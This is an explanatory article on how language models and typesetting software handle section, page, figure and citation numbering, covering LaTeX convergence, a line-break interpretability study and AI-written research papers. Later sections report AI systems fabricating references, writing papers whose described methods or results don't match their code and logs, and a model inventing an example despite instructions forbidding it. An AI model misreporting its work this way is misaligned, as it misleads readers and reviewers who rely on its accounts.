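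A further experiment shows that the models could have written more. He and colleagues changed the probabilities while Qwen2.5-7B was writing. Their program made the next heading much more likely once a section was long enough, and it blocked the end-of-text token until the model had reached the last section. On the 100-section task, the average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, and another model rated the content of the stories as highly as before. So Qwen2.5-7B had stopped because an ending was too probable. The program ensures that Section 5 exists, but it doesn't check whether the section contains what the introduction said it would.

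The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and most users now have much stronger ones, so the exact failure rates are out of date. But some differences between the older models already show what helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, scored best for exact length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned first, it drafted the text, counted the words and revised the draft. This worked for short texts but failed for long ones.

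### Setups and payoffs in stories

Fiction makes many commitments without numbering them. If chapter 2 describes a locked drawer at length (the setup), readers expect somebody to open it (the payoff). The payoff can come in any later chapter and take many forms, so a program can't check for it by comparing numbers with headings.

A model writing a murder mystery may not have chosen the murderer when it writes the first clue. Each clue then rules out some suspects, much as each answer in twenty questions rules out some objects. The model can choose the murderer late if somebody still fits all the clues. But it may write clues that no suspect fits, a failure like GPT-4o's in Huang and colleagues' game. A researcher could apply Baldelli and colleagues' method by stopping the story halfway, having the model finish it twenty times, and checking whether the murderer is always the same person. Different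 murderers would show that the first half hadn't determined who did it, though every ending might still be convincing.

The long-output benchmarks don't test whether a model follows up on a setup it has written. In the story tasks by He and colleagues, the prompt may require a given chapter to start with a certain letter, include a certain word or keep to a certain theme. These requirements are explicit, whereas a setup only implies that something should follow. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that struggles with explicit requirements will probably do worse with implicit ones, such as those in stories, but they didn't test this.

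The diaries offer some informal evidence. The models often recorded warm weather in San Francisco all year, even in December, and wrote about activities that didn't suit the diarist's job, although the job was in the prompt and available for every entry. About 45% of the long outputs contained a lot of repetition, even when the prompt specified different times or places.

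## What about numbers that depend on the page layout?

A table of contents gives two numbers for each section. In the entry "5 Experiments ..... 6", the 5 is the section number and the 6 is the page. Anyone can work out the 5 by counting the numbered headings in the source file. The 6 depends on how much fits on a page, which varies with the font, the margins and the height of every earlier figure. In the running example, a larger font may move the experiments to page 8, but they stay in Section 5.

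| What the text prints | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Section, equation or theorem number | Order of the source |
| Figure number | Order of the captions in the source |
| Page number | Layout |
| "On the next page", "above", "below" | Layout |
| Footnote number that starts again on each page | Order and layout |

LaTeX numbers figures in source order, but it may move a figure to the top of a page. A figure that follows a sentence in the source can therefore appear above it in print, as Mittelbach warns in *The varioref package* (2024). "The figure below" is then wrong. The package's `\vref` command adjusts the wording to the layout. It prints only the figure's number if the figure is on the same page, adds "on the following page" if it is one page later, and gives the page number if it is further away.

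### Numbers that change themselves

Let $f(p)$ be the page on which the target lands when the text prints the page number $p$. The printed number is right if

$$f(p) = p,$$

and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. For section numbers, the corresponding function is constant, because the experiments come fifth whatever number the introduction prints. LaTeX can find the number in one pass and print it in the next. But a page number takes up room on the page, so printing a different one can move the target.

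An extra pass is usually enough. Suppose a paper's contents list will fill one page. On the first pass, LaTeX has no entries to put in the list, so the experiments start on page 6. The second pass prints the list with page 6 for the experiments, but the list itself pushes them to page 7. The third pass prints the correct page number, and nothing moves.

Sometimes the numbers never settle, no matter how many passes you run. The TeX FAQ's *Rerun messages won't go away* describes a document with Roman page numbers and a reference to something on page ix. The table shows five passes of this example, assuming the question marks printed in the first pass leave the target on page ix.

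| Pass | Reference prints | Target lands on page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?? | ix |
| 2 | ix | x |
| 3 | x | ix |
| 4 | ix | x |
| 5 | x | ix |

In some documents, printing "ix" as a page reference takes just enough room to push the target onto page x. Printing "x" takes less room, so the target moves back to page ix, and neither number is right. The author has to change the text slightly, and adding or deleting a comma is often enough.

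A page reference can keep changing forever only if a later page has a narrower number. If later numbers were always at least as wide, and a wider number could only push the target later, every pass would move the target in the same direction until it stopped. In Roman numerals, however, "x" is narrower than "ix" and "v" is narrower than "iv". Scroggs (2019), in *A non-converging LaTeX document*, used the second pair to write a file that needs no add-on packages. Its output alternates between four pages, which repeatedly give the last page as v, and five pages, which give it as iv.

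Ordinary digits can cause the same trouble. A user of Prince, a program that makes PDFs, reported that it had been resolving cross-references for hours without finishing. Prokopetz, in *Prince enters infinite loop of "resolving cross-references"*, later traced this to a page number on a nearly full line. When the number ended in 0, the line wrapped and pushed the next heading onto a new page. That changed the 0 to a 1, which was presumably narrower in that font, so the line fitted again and the heading moved back, restoring the 0.

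A document can also fail to settle because it keeps growing. The LaTeX file in Gaspar's *Does not suffice to run latex a finite number of times* looks up the page number of its last page, prints that many pages, and then adds one more. Here $f(p) = p + 1$, which has no fixed point.

A page can end in the middle of a phrase such as "on the next page". Mittelbach warns that the document may then switch between two wordings forever, so varioref stops with an error whenever one of its phrases runs across a page break. The author then has to replace that `\vref` with an ordinary `\ref`.

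### Finding the label that keeps moving

LaTeX normally warns that labels may have changed but doesn't name them. The package described in Dunn's *The labelschanged package* (2024) repeats LaTeX's comparison at the end of the document and prints the name and both values of every label that differs. For the document in the table, it would print the label's name with "ix" and "x" beside it, but the author would still have to fix the text.

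Dunn lists three common causes. The first is phrases that change with their position, like those varioref produces, and the second is references inside footnotes or margin notes. The third is a false alarm that can occur when characters in a heading or caption act as LaTeX commands and make two identical values look different. Giving LaTeX a second, simpler version of the heading for the contents list may stop the warning.

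The list of changed labels can be long, since one moved page break shifts everything after it. Prokopetz's document had dozens. Prokopetz pointed out that the cause almost has to be between the last label that didn't move and the first one that did.

Typst stops after five layout attempts because, according to the release post for version 0.15, nobody can tell in general whether a document's layout will ever stop changing. Before that version, Typst warned only that the layout had not converged, and users who couldn't guess the reason had to remove parts of the document until the warning disappeared. Since June 2026, Typst has also reported which value kept changing and what it was on each attempt. In the post's example, a document counts its own headings and then prints one more heading than it counted. The warning points to the line that does the counting and lists the results as 0, 1,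 2, 3, 4 and 5.

According to its source code, Typst still returns the fifth layout as the finished document. If it laid out the text in the table above in the same way, the PDF would give page x for something on page ix. A script that only checks whether Typst produced a file would not detect this error. Prince now has an option for automated jobs that turns unsettled references into an error.

An author can avoid the circular dependency between a number and the layout by printing the number in a fixed-width box. Every possible number then takes up the same space, so changing it can't move anything.

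### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

A model has much less information about layout than typesetting software does, because it receives tokens and not pages. But it can follow one kind of layout, which is line breaks at a fixed width. In old emails, source code and court rulings, lines often break before they exceed a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends.

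Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

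Haiku first has to count characters, although its tokens don't include their lengths. Attention heads in the first layers make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, then correct it for long and short words. A probe predicted the resulting count after an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 means perfect prediction. Another type of probe was typically off by about five characters, so the count is slightly imprecise.

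The activations for different counts follow a twisted curve, and six numbers are enough to describe 95% of the variation along it. The curve can fit 150 counts into a small space and still keep them clearly apart, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to do so.

The curve then also helps the model estimate the distance to the end of the line. The activations at earlier line breaks record how long those lines were. Some attention heads in effect rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for line width, but with a small offset, so a count of 45, for example, might match best with a width of 50. Such a head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them.

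Finally, Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. This takes planning one word ahead, since the model must predict a likely next word before it can determine whether to break the line. In its late layers, the model represents the two lengths along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text, its AUC was 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

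They also deleted the part of the activations that holds the character count, which made Haiku's predictions much worse where a line break came next but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average ones for other counts changed whether Haiku broke the line. Changing its estimate of the characters remaining had the same effect.

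Some character sequences can disrupt this mechanism. In records of changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where a line count may restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the prose example without changing the line's length, the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model failed to predict the new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code.

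### The same test in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a 2026 study from T-Tech, Sinii and Balagansky repeated the measurements on text wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe for character count ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 |

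The probe result for GPT-2 comes from a single model. Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size isn't the main reason for the difference. Sinii and Balagansky think it depends more on how much wrapped text the models saw in training. They measured the models' activations but didn't change them, so their results can't show whether a model uses the count.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar spiral of character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. When they deleted the three directions that contain it, the model's line breaks became much less accurate, whereas deleting three random directions made little difference. So the mechanism, at least in outline, isn't unique to Haiku.

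Llama is not very good at the task, though. At widths of up to 300 characters, it missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Ordinary training on the task reduced the average to 4.6. Todd and colleagues also trained the model to make its spiral more regular, without correcting its line breaks, and the error still fell to 7.3. But copying the more regular spiral into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the spiral can't be the whole explanation.

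Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in other kinds of layout. In three open models, probes could identify a token's table column at least 98% of the time, but its row only 75% to 82%. Bassi and Tomar didn't test line breaks, or whether the models use this information when they write.

### Page numbers in a contents list written first

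A model's ability to wrap text at a fixed width doesn't show that it can also estimate where its pages will end. In wrapped text, the earlier lines show the width, and each line break restarts the count, so an error in one line doesn't carry over to the next. A source file has no such marks where its pages will end. Each character in wrapped text also counts as one, but in most printed fonts an "m" is wider than an "i".

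A LaTeX file may state some of the missing facts, such as the font size and the margins, in its first few lines. It doesn't contain the widths of the letters, which are in the font's files, and `\includegraphics{error-curve}` doesn't give the height of the picture. If the experiments come after 3,000 words and two figures, the page they start on depends on both the widths of the letters and the heights of the figures.

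| Words on a full page | Height of each figure | Experiments start on |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Half a page | Page 8 |
| 750 | Half a page | Page 6 |
| 750 | A quarter of a page | Page 5 |

When the contents list comes first, the 3,000 words don't exist yet either. A model can make "Section 5" correct by writing three sections between the introduction and the experiments, but to make "page 6" correct it would have to control the length of everything before the experiments to within a page. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, no model consistently got within about 740 words of a 4,096-word target. Today's models may control length more closely, but they would still need to know how many words fit on a page. Errors also add up, so a model that underestimates length by 10% would list a heading on page 36 when it is actually on page 40.

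Many finished books and reports contain correct contents lists, so a model trained on them learns to write plausible ones, with page numbers that rise at a believable rate. Text extracted from a PDF may also include the number printed at the foot of each page. A model imitating this format could write page numbers into its text and make them match its contents list. But those numbers would be ordinary characters, and the software would still determine where the real page breaks fall. In a chat window, there are no pages for the numbers to refer to.

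Typed page numbers go out of date like typed section numbers, and no software warns about them. A model writing LaTeX can avoid them with `\tableofcontents`, which makes LaTeX generate the table of contents. If the model has already typed one, a program can check its page numbers more easily than a reference like "Section 5 gives the proof", because each entry contains the heading it points to. The program only has to find that heading in the finished PDF and compare the page numbers.

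## How are numbered citations put in order in generated text?

The correct number for the citation "[7]" in the running example depends on whether the publisher numbers works in order of first mention or alphabetically by author.

Many medical journals number references in the order the text first cites them, which is the rule in the *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Later citations of the same work reuse its number.

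### Which rule can a left-to-right writer follow?

In order of first mention, the number of a source $s$ is

$$n(s) = 1 + \text{the number of different works cited before } s \text{ first appears}.$$

A model can number citations in order of first appearance without planning ahead, because everything it needs is already in its context. If the work already has a number, the model copies it. Otherwise, it adds one to the highest number so far, although it can miscount.

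In alphabetical order, the number is

$$n(s) = 1 + \text{the number of works in the finished list that sort before } s.$$

Suppose a paper cites Young, Adams and Moore, in that order, and the last section then adds Baker.

| Work, in order of citation | Number by first mention | Alphabetical number without Baker | Alphabetical number with Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Adams | 2 | 1 | 1 |
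| Moore | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Baker | 4 | none | 2 |

When references are numbered alphabetically, first citing Baker on the last page raises Young's number on the first page by one. A model that writes "[7]" must therefore cite exactly six works that sort earlier. It could choose sources to make the number correct, but an author's surname is a bad reason to choose a source. The model needs the complete reference list in its context before it writes the first citation.

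Even numbering by first mention sometimes depends on later text. Under ICMJE rules, works cited only in a table or figure caption are numbered from the place where the text first mentions that table or figure. Suppose the introduction has cited four works when it mentions Table 1, and the table, three pages later, cites three works that the text never does. Those three are [5], [6] and [7], so the next new work in the introduction is [8]. The model writes that "[8]" before it writes the table, but the number is correct only if the table cites exactly three new works and no later section cites them in its text.

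ICMJE also numbers the figures themselves by first mention, whereas LaTeX numbers them by the order of their captions. If the error curve is the first figure that the introduction mentions, it should be Figure 1 in a medical journal, not Figure 3.

Footnotes also complicate the order because a citation in a footnote is at the bottom of the page but belongs to a sentence further up. JabRef's *Order of appearance of citation groups* explains how JabRef, a reference manager, handles this in the word processor LibreOffice. JabRef treats the citation as if it stood at the footnote mark, then sorts all citations by their position on the screen, from top to bottom. If the user displays two pages side by side, a citation near the top of the second page can therefore come before one near the bottom of the first.

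### Copying an identifier instead of a number

Many chatbots and research tools search for sources, put the results into the model's context, and have the model cite them. In the simplest version, the software numbers the search results and the model copies a number after each claim. These numbers follow the order of the search results, so the first citation in the answer may well be "[4]", and the software has to renumber them.

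OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends fixed identifiers. The developer first decides whether a citation can point to a whole document, a block of text such as a paragraph, or a range of lines. OpenAI considers blocks the best choice for most systems. Each citable item goes into the context with an identifier such as `turn0file1`. After a claim, the model writes the identifier between special characters that mark the start and end of the citation. The software then looks up the identifier and replaces the whole citation with a readable link.

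Like a LaTeX label, the identifier lets the model cite a source without knowing its final number. But the model has to copy the identifier exactly, and OpenAI's sample instructions forbid inventing one. OpenAI also advises developers to use the citation format its models were trained on, because unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, especially on complex tasks or when the model can do only a little reasoning.

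Software can number these citations while the answer is still appearing, because a number assigned by first mention depends only on earlier text. The program just has to hold back each marker until it is complete. A chat window can show a correct "[2]" immediately, but it can't do the same for "Section 5" or for an alphabetical list.

### Renumbering separately written sections

Numbering citations becomes harder when a system writes several sections at once. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that researches a topic, makes an outline and writes an article from it. For each section, STORM selects sources whose content resembles the section's headings, and a model writes the section with citations. STORM writes all the sections in parallel and then joins them, so the number of works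 cited in Sections 1 and 2 isn't settled while the model is writing Section 3.

When comparing STORM with other systems, *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) let it collect 30 references per section title, or up to 240 for an article with eight sections. Shao and colleagues don't describe how STORM merges them. Some other open-source tools keep one table for the whole document and number each web address when it first appears.

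The general procedure has four steps:

1. Give every source a key that is the same in all sections, such as its web address or its DOI (a permanent identifier for publications).
2. In each section, replace every local number with the key of the source it stands for.
3. Put the sections in their final order and read them from the beginning. Whenever a new key appears, give it the next unused number.
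4. Replace the keys with their numbers, and print the reference list in that order.

Suppose two models have each written a section, with these local lists:

| Local number | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moore | Baker |
| 2 | Young | Young |
| 3 | Adams | none |

Section A reads "Large steps make training unstable [2], but smaller ones help [1]." Section B reads "The data come from a survey [1], and the error measure is standard [2]." The program goes through the four citations in order:

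| Citation | Key | Already numbered? | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] in Section A | Young | No | 1 |
| [1] in Section A | Moore | No | 2 |
| [1] in Section B | Baker | No | 3 |
| [2] in Section B | Young | Yes | 1 |

The joined text is:

> Large steps make training unstable [1], but smaller ones help [2]. The data come from a survey [3], and the error measure is standard [1].

The reference list is now Young, Moore, Baker. Adams drops out because neither section cites that work.

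Adding 3 to all of Section B's numbers would keep Baker and Moore apart, but it would list Young twice, as 2 and as 5. Replacing the numbers directly, without using keys, would also fail. In Section A, 1 and 2 have to change places, and a program that turns every "[2]" into "[1]", and then every "[1]" into "[2]", leaves "[2]" in both places.

For an alphabetical list, the program has to collect all the keys and sort them before it assigns any numbers. Reading the document twice may be convenient even for a list in citation order. In *Exporting numbered citations in html with unsorted numbered bibliography*, jkitchin used one pass to collect the citations and work out their replacements, and a second to insert them.

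Renumbering should come last, whichever method a system uses. After joining the sections, STORM has a model delete repeated material, which can remove the first or only citation of a source. A model then writes a summary for the top of the article, and any citation in it would come before all the others. Human editing causes the same problems, so Typefi's *Bibliographic Citation Renumbering*, the documentation for a publishing tool, tells users to finish copyediting first.

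### Which check catches which mistake?

| Mistake | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number outside the list | "[9]", with eight entries | Compare each number with the length of the list |
| Duplicate entry | Young is both 2 and 5 | Compare DOIs, titles and tidied web addresses |
| Gap | The text cites 1, 2 and 4, but never 3 | Compare the numbers in the text with those in the list |
| Number left unchanged after an edit | "[3]" now points to the new third entry | Compare the source behind each citation before and after the edit |
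| Raw marker | `turn0search0` in a sentence | Search the text for known markers |

A citation number with no matching entry in the reference list is a dangling reference, and a program can usually find it immediately. But the software may hide the mistake by filling in a valid number. In Google Cloud's *Class CitationSource (0.13.12)*, a citation is a position in the reference list, counting from 0. The position also defaults to 0 if nothing sets it, so a citation with no source looks the same as a citation of the first source.

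A reference list can still contain duplicates because one source may have several web addresses. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, ChatGPT sometimes adds `utm_source=chatgpt.com` to the end of a link. A program that compares addresses character by character would treat the links with and without this ending as two sources, so it should remove such endings first.

Gaps in the numbering often come from reference entries that the text never cites. Wikipedia's editors list these as a common mistake in AI-written articles, along with citations to named sources that have no entry. Wikipedia's software shows an error for each unused entry.

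Numbers that are out of date after an edit are the hardest of these to find. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, gives the example of a sentence that cites Johnson as [3], followed by one that cites Meiers as [4]. If the author swaps the sentences, [4] comes before [3]. JMIR tells authors to leave the numbers alone because its typesetting software will later renumber both the text and the reference list.

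Suppose a program, or a model editing the file, renumbers the citations in the text but not the reference list. The sentences cite [3] and then [4], every number has an entry, and there are no gaps. But the sentence about Meiers now points to Johnson's paper, and vice versa. Checking the sequence of numbers would not catch either error. Typefi's tool checks after renumbering that each citation still matches its source.

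### Markers left in published text

A marker that the software doesn't recognise can end up in the text the reader sees. Wikipedia's editors have found fragments such as `contentReference[oaicite:1]` in articles, and regard them as unambiguous evidence of chatbot use. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* dates another ChatGPT fragment, `turn0search0`, to February 2025.

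The problem persisted in later models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, a developer using GPT-5.2 reported fragments like `citeturn1` in the middle of sentences. The reply was that no known prompt change prevents this, and that developers should build their links from the citation data in each response. In *Unexpected reference tokens appearing in assistant output*, another developer had switched off the display of sources, but the app's users still occasionally saw `filecite` and `turn4fileX`.

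The best-known case is the "MAHA Report" on children's health, which a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published in May 2025. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post story, says that some links in the report's 522 footnotes contained "oaicite". At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once. The White House removed one of these "oaicite" markers on the Thursday afternoon after the first news reports, and another that evening.

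A search for "oaicite" before publication would have found both markers. But a leftover marker doesn't show that the source is wrong. The second one was attached to a real article about baby formula. Deleting the marker doesn't make a source more reliable, and several studies the report cited without a marker didn't exist.

### A correct number for a paper that doesn't exist

No check on numbering would have caught the invented studies in the MAHA report. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, found that their citations were correctly formatted, named reputable journals and had realistic DOIs. One cited a supposed paper on adolescents' mental health, but a search for its title found nothing, its DOI didn't work, and the journal details led to a different article.

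*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models invent references. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing entry, with its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models came from eight developers, dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers then looked for each title in four databases, checked close matches by hand, and tested whether the identifier led to the same paper.

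| Result | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| No paper with that title found ("fabricated") | 55.4% |
| Real paper, with an identifier that leads to it ("verifiable") | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

Even verifiable references often had mistakes. The journal and year were almost always right, but the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and made up the others. Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field. For the five models released in 2026, this rose to 31.8%, but 35.3% of their responses were still fabricated.

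Models that were about equally good at finding a real paper could differ a lot in how well they described it.

| Model | Verifiable references | Authors correct, among these | Every field correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the last measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Declining is still much better for an author than inventing a reference, because a gap in the list is easy to notice. At the other extreme, Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references.

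These rates probably don't apply to ordinary writing with a search tool, because the models had to answer from memory and the prompt asked for a complete reference. Also, 50 of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when published, so there may be no real paper that fits some of them. The models rarely repeated the published fabrication and generally made up a new one.

Identifiers are particularly hard for models to recall, because nothing in a paper's title or subject determines the digits. In an earlier test, Li, Zhang and Cui (2025) asked 15 models for papers with links to an online repository. Some links from GPT-3.5 ended in sequences like 67890 and 54321, which didn't belong to any paper. An invented identifier can also belong to a different paper. In Topaz and colleagues' study, one model gave the exact title of a real paper on fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier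 of a paper on orthodontics. A program that only checks whether each link works would accept this reference, so the program also has to compare the linked paper's title with the title in the list.

Topaz and colleagues suggest connecting models to a database and copying the full record from it, instead of letting the model fill in the author names. This works well with the identifiers that OpenAI recommends. The model writes only the identifier and the software supplies the entry, so an identifier that isn't in the search results has no entry to display.

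A real, correctly numbered source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Shao and colleagues found such errors in STORM's articles, although STORM cites sources it has retrieved. An article on the Crimean Bridge dated its completion to June 2020. According to the page it cited, the bridge opened to freight trains that month, and a passenger train had already crossed it in December 2019. Another article, on the material LK-99, compared the material's performance with that of a video game and cited a source about the game.

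## How often are references missing or wrong in model-written papers?

The best baseline comes from published papers, most of which people presumably wrote themselves. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, three leading machine learning venues. In the checker, GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that contradicts a table, then rechecks each one to discard false alarms. A smaller model sorts the remaining mistakes into four categories.

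The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Of these, 5.3% were cross-reference errors, or about one for every four papers. For example, one NeurIPS paper discusses Figures 7(a) to 7(d), but Figure 7 has no such panels. The paragraph is about the four panels of Figure 2. Both the checker and a human reviewer rated this mistake as minor.

### Why the true rate is probably higher

Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to estimate how many the checker misses. The checker found 60% of the planted errors overall but only 53.8% of the cross-reference errors, the lowest share of the four categories.

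The checker also raises false alarms. The researchers examined all 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 of the published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, so about one in six was a false alarm. Some false alarms came from the software that turned the PDFs into text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, and the checker then reported the formula as wrong.

The two corrections pull in opposite directions, but the missed errors matter more.

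| Estimate | Cross-reference errors per paper |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 0.25 |
| After removing false alarms (× 0.832) | 0.21 |
| After adding missed errors (÷ 0.538) | 0.38 |

This suggests about two errors for every five papers. If a paper has 40 references to its own sections, figures and equations, roughly one reference in 100 is wrong or dangling.

The result is only a rough guide. The 53.8% comes from a fraction of the 90 planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The precision covers all four categories together, so it may not hold for cross-references. It also comes from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one serious mistake, and these aren't typical of the whole set.

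Some cross-reference errors are probably counted in other categories. When a mistake fits more than one category, the checker uses the first that applies in this order: tables and figures, mathematics, cross-references, text. Suppose the text reads "Figure 3 shows the error curve", but Figure 3 is a bar chart. The reference is wrong, but the checker would put the error under tables and figures because the figure and the text are inconsistent.

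The baseline has two other limits. It covers only finished papers, whose authors mostly let software number the sections and had months to notice mistakes, so it doesn't measure errors in first drafts. Some of the more recent authors may also have used language models.

### "Conclusions Here"

Early model-written papers had much cruder faults. In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a program that uses a language model to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors, and the other seven became papers of six to eight pages.

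Four of the seven papers had structural faults, such as missing, misplaced or repeated figures, duplicated text, and a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here". The placeholder probably came from the ready-made LaTeX template that the program fills in. In a paper with that placeholder, a labelled reference to the conclusion would print a valid number but lead readers to an empty section.

Four of the seven papers also contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the program was supposed to compare the settings 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it used 2 every time.

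The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but didn't flag the missing sections, repeated text and formatting errors. It processes only the text of a PDF, so it can't detect whether a figure is there.

This evaluation covers one topic and a model from May 2024, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest. Later systems produce papers that look finished, with faults that are harder to see.

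### Headings that should have been captions

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a newer system and includes an audit of 20 papers the system wrote. In 17 of them, a figure caption had become a section heading. The headings began with `![`, which marks an image in Markdown, a simpler text format. So the error probably arose when software converted the text to LaTeX, not when the model wrote the caption.

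This kind of fault changes the numbering just as inserting a new section would, so typed references to later sections become wrong. If the figure has lost its caption altogether, every later figure number also falls by one.

In 16 of the 20 papers, a figure appeared twice. If both copies have a caption, the number of every later figure increases by one.

The audit also found text from the system's internal notes in the body of nine papers. The software had deleted a few citation keys without repairing the wording around them, which left gaps in the sentences.

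### Missing figures and invented results

Other systems have the opposite problem and produce hardly any figures. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five systems, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 15 papers each about problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. They then compared each paper's description of its method with the code.

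Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three general-purpose coding agents a topic and brief guidelines, and each agent wrote 39 papers. Two researchers inspected every paper with its code and logs, and checked whether the reported results matched those files.

| System | Papers | Figures per paper | Papers that don't match the records |
|---|---|---|---|
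| AI Scientist-v2 | 15 | 0.0 | 10 (method) |
| AI-Researcher | 15 | 0.1 | 3 (method) |
| DeepScientist | 15 | 1.3 | 10 (method) |
| ScientistOne | 15 | 3.8 | 1 (method) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 4.3 | 12 (method) |
| Kimi Code, with K2.5 | 39 | 0.8 | 77% (results) |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 39 | 4.1 | 5% (results) |
| Claude Code, with Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4.8 | 31% (results) |

None of the 15 papers from AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana's first system, had any figures, so a sentence like "Figure 3 shows the error curve" would be a dangling reference in any of them. But Meng and colleagues had to change the system heavily to make it work on their tasks, and it may do better on the machine-learning experiments it was designed for. They also exclude it from comparisons of method and code because the changes affected those too.

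A paper can have many figures and still be unreliable. Of the five systems that Meng and colleagues tested, AutoResearchClaw produced papers with the most figures and the worst match between method and code. One paper describes a scheduling program called STAR, with a compact way of encoding conflicts and a fast approximation that replaces the full simulator. The code has neither, and it runs the full simulator at every step. The mismatch arose because one group of stages writes the code and another writes the paper, and the model that writes the paper gets no information about how the code works.

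Even ScientistOne, which checks each claim against the experiment records, produced one paper whose described method doesn't match its code. The paper describes an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but the code follows fixed rules and never calls a language model.

Sometimes a paper reports a real result but attributes it to the wrong experiment, an error similar to a wrong reference. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reports a score of 25.39 for its final program, but that program scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment with one component removed.

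Revising a paper can also introduce invented evidence. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that revises each paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments, for example that important parameter details are missing. If the experiment records don't contain a missing detail, an agent like this can add it only by inventing it. In a test by Oh and colleagues, a model was told that a paper lacked a concrete example and made one up, although its instructions forbade this. The question, answers and numbers in the example appeared nowhere in the manuscript or the experiment records.

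In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used their own system to write 166 papers on AI without human help. They then recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. Recurring problems included narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity issues.

The problem often can't be detected from the paper alone. Zhang and colleagues also had an automatic reviewer score the papers without seeing the code. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR 2025. Its average dropped by 0.85 when reviewing agents could see the code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) likewise reports that automatic auditors are much more accurate with logs and code than with the paper alone at identifying hidden faults, such as choosing which results to report after seeing them all.

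### Sections that don't use one another

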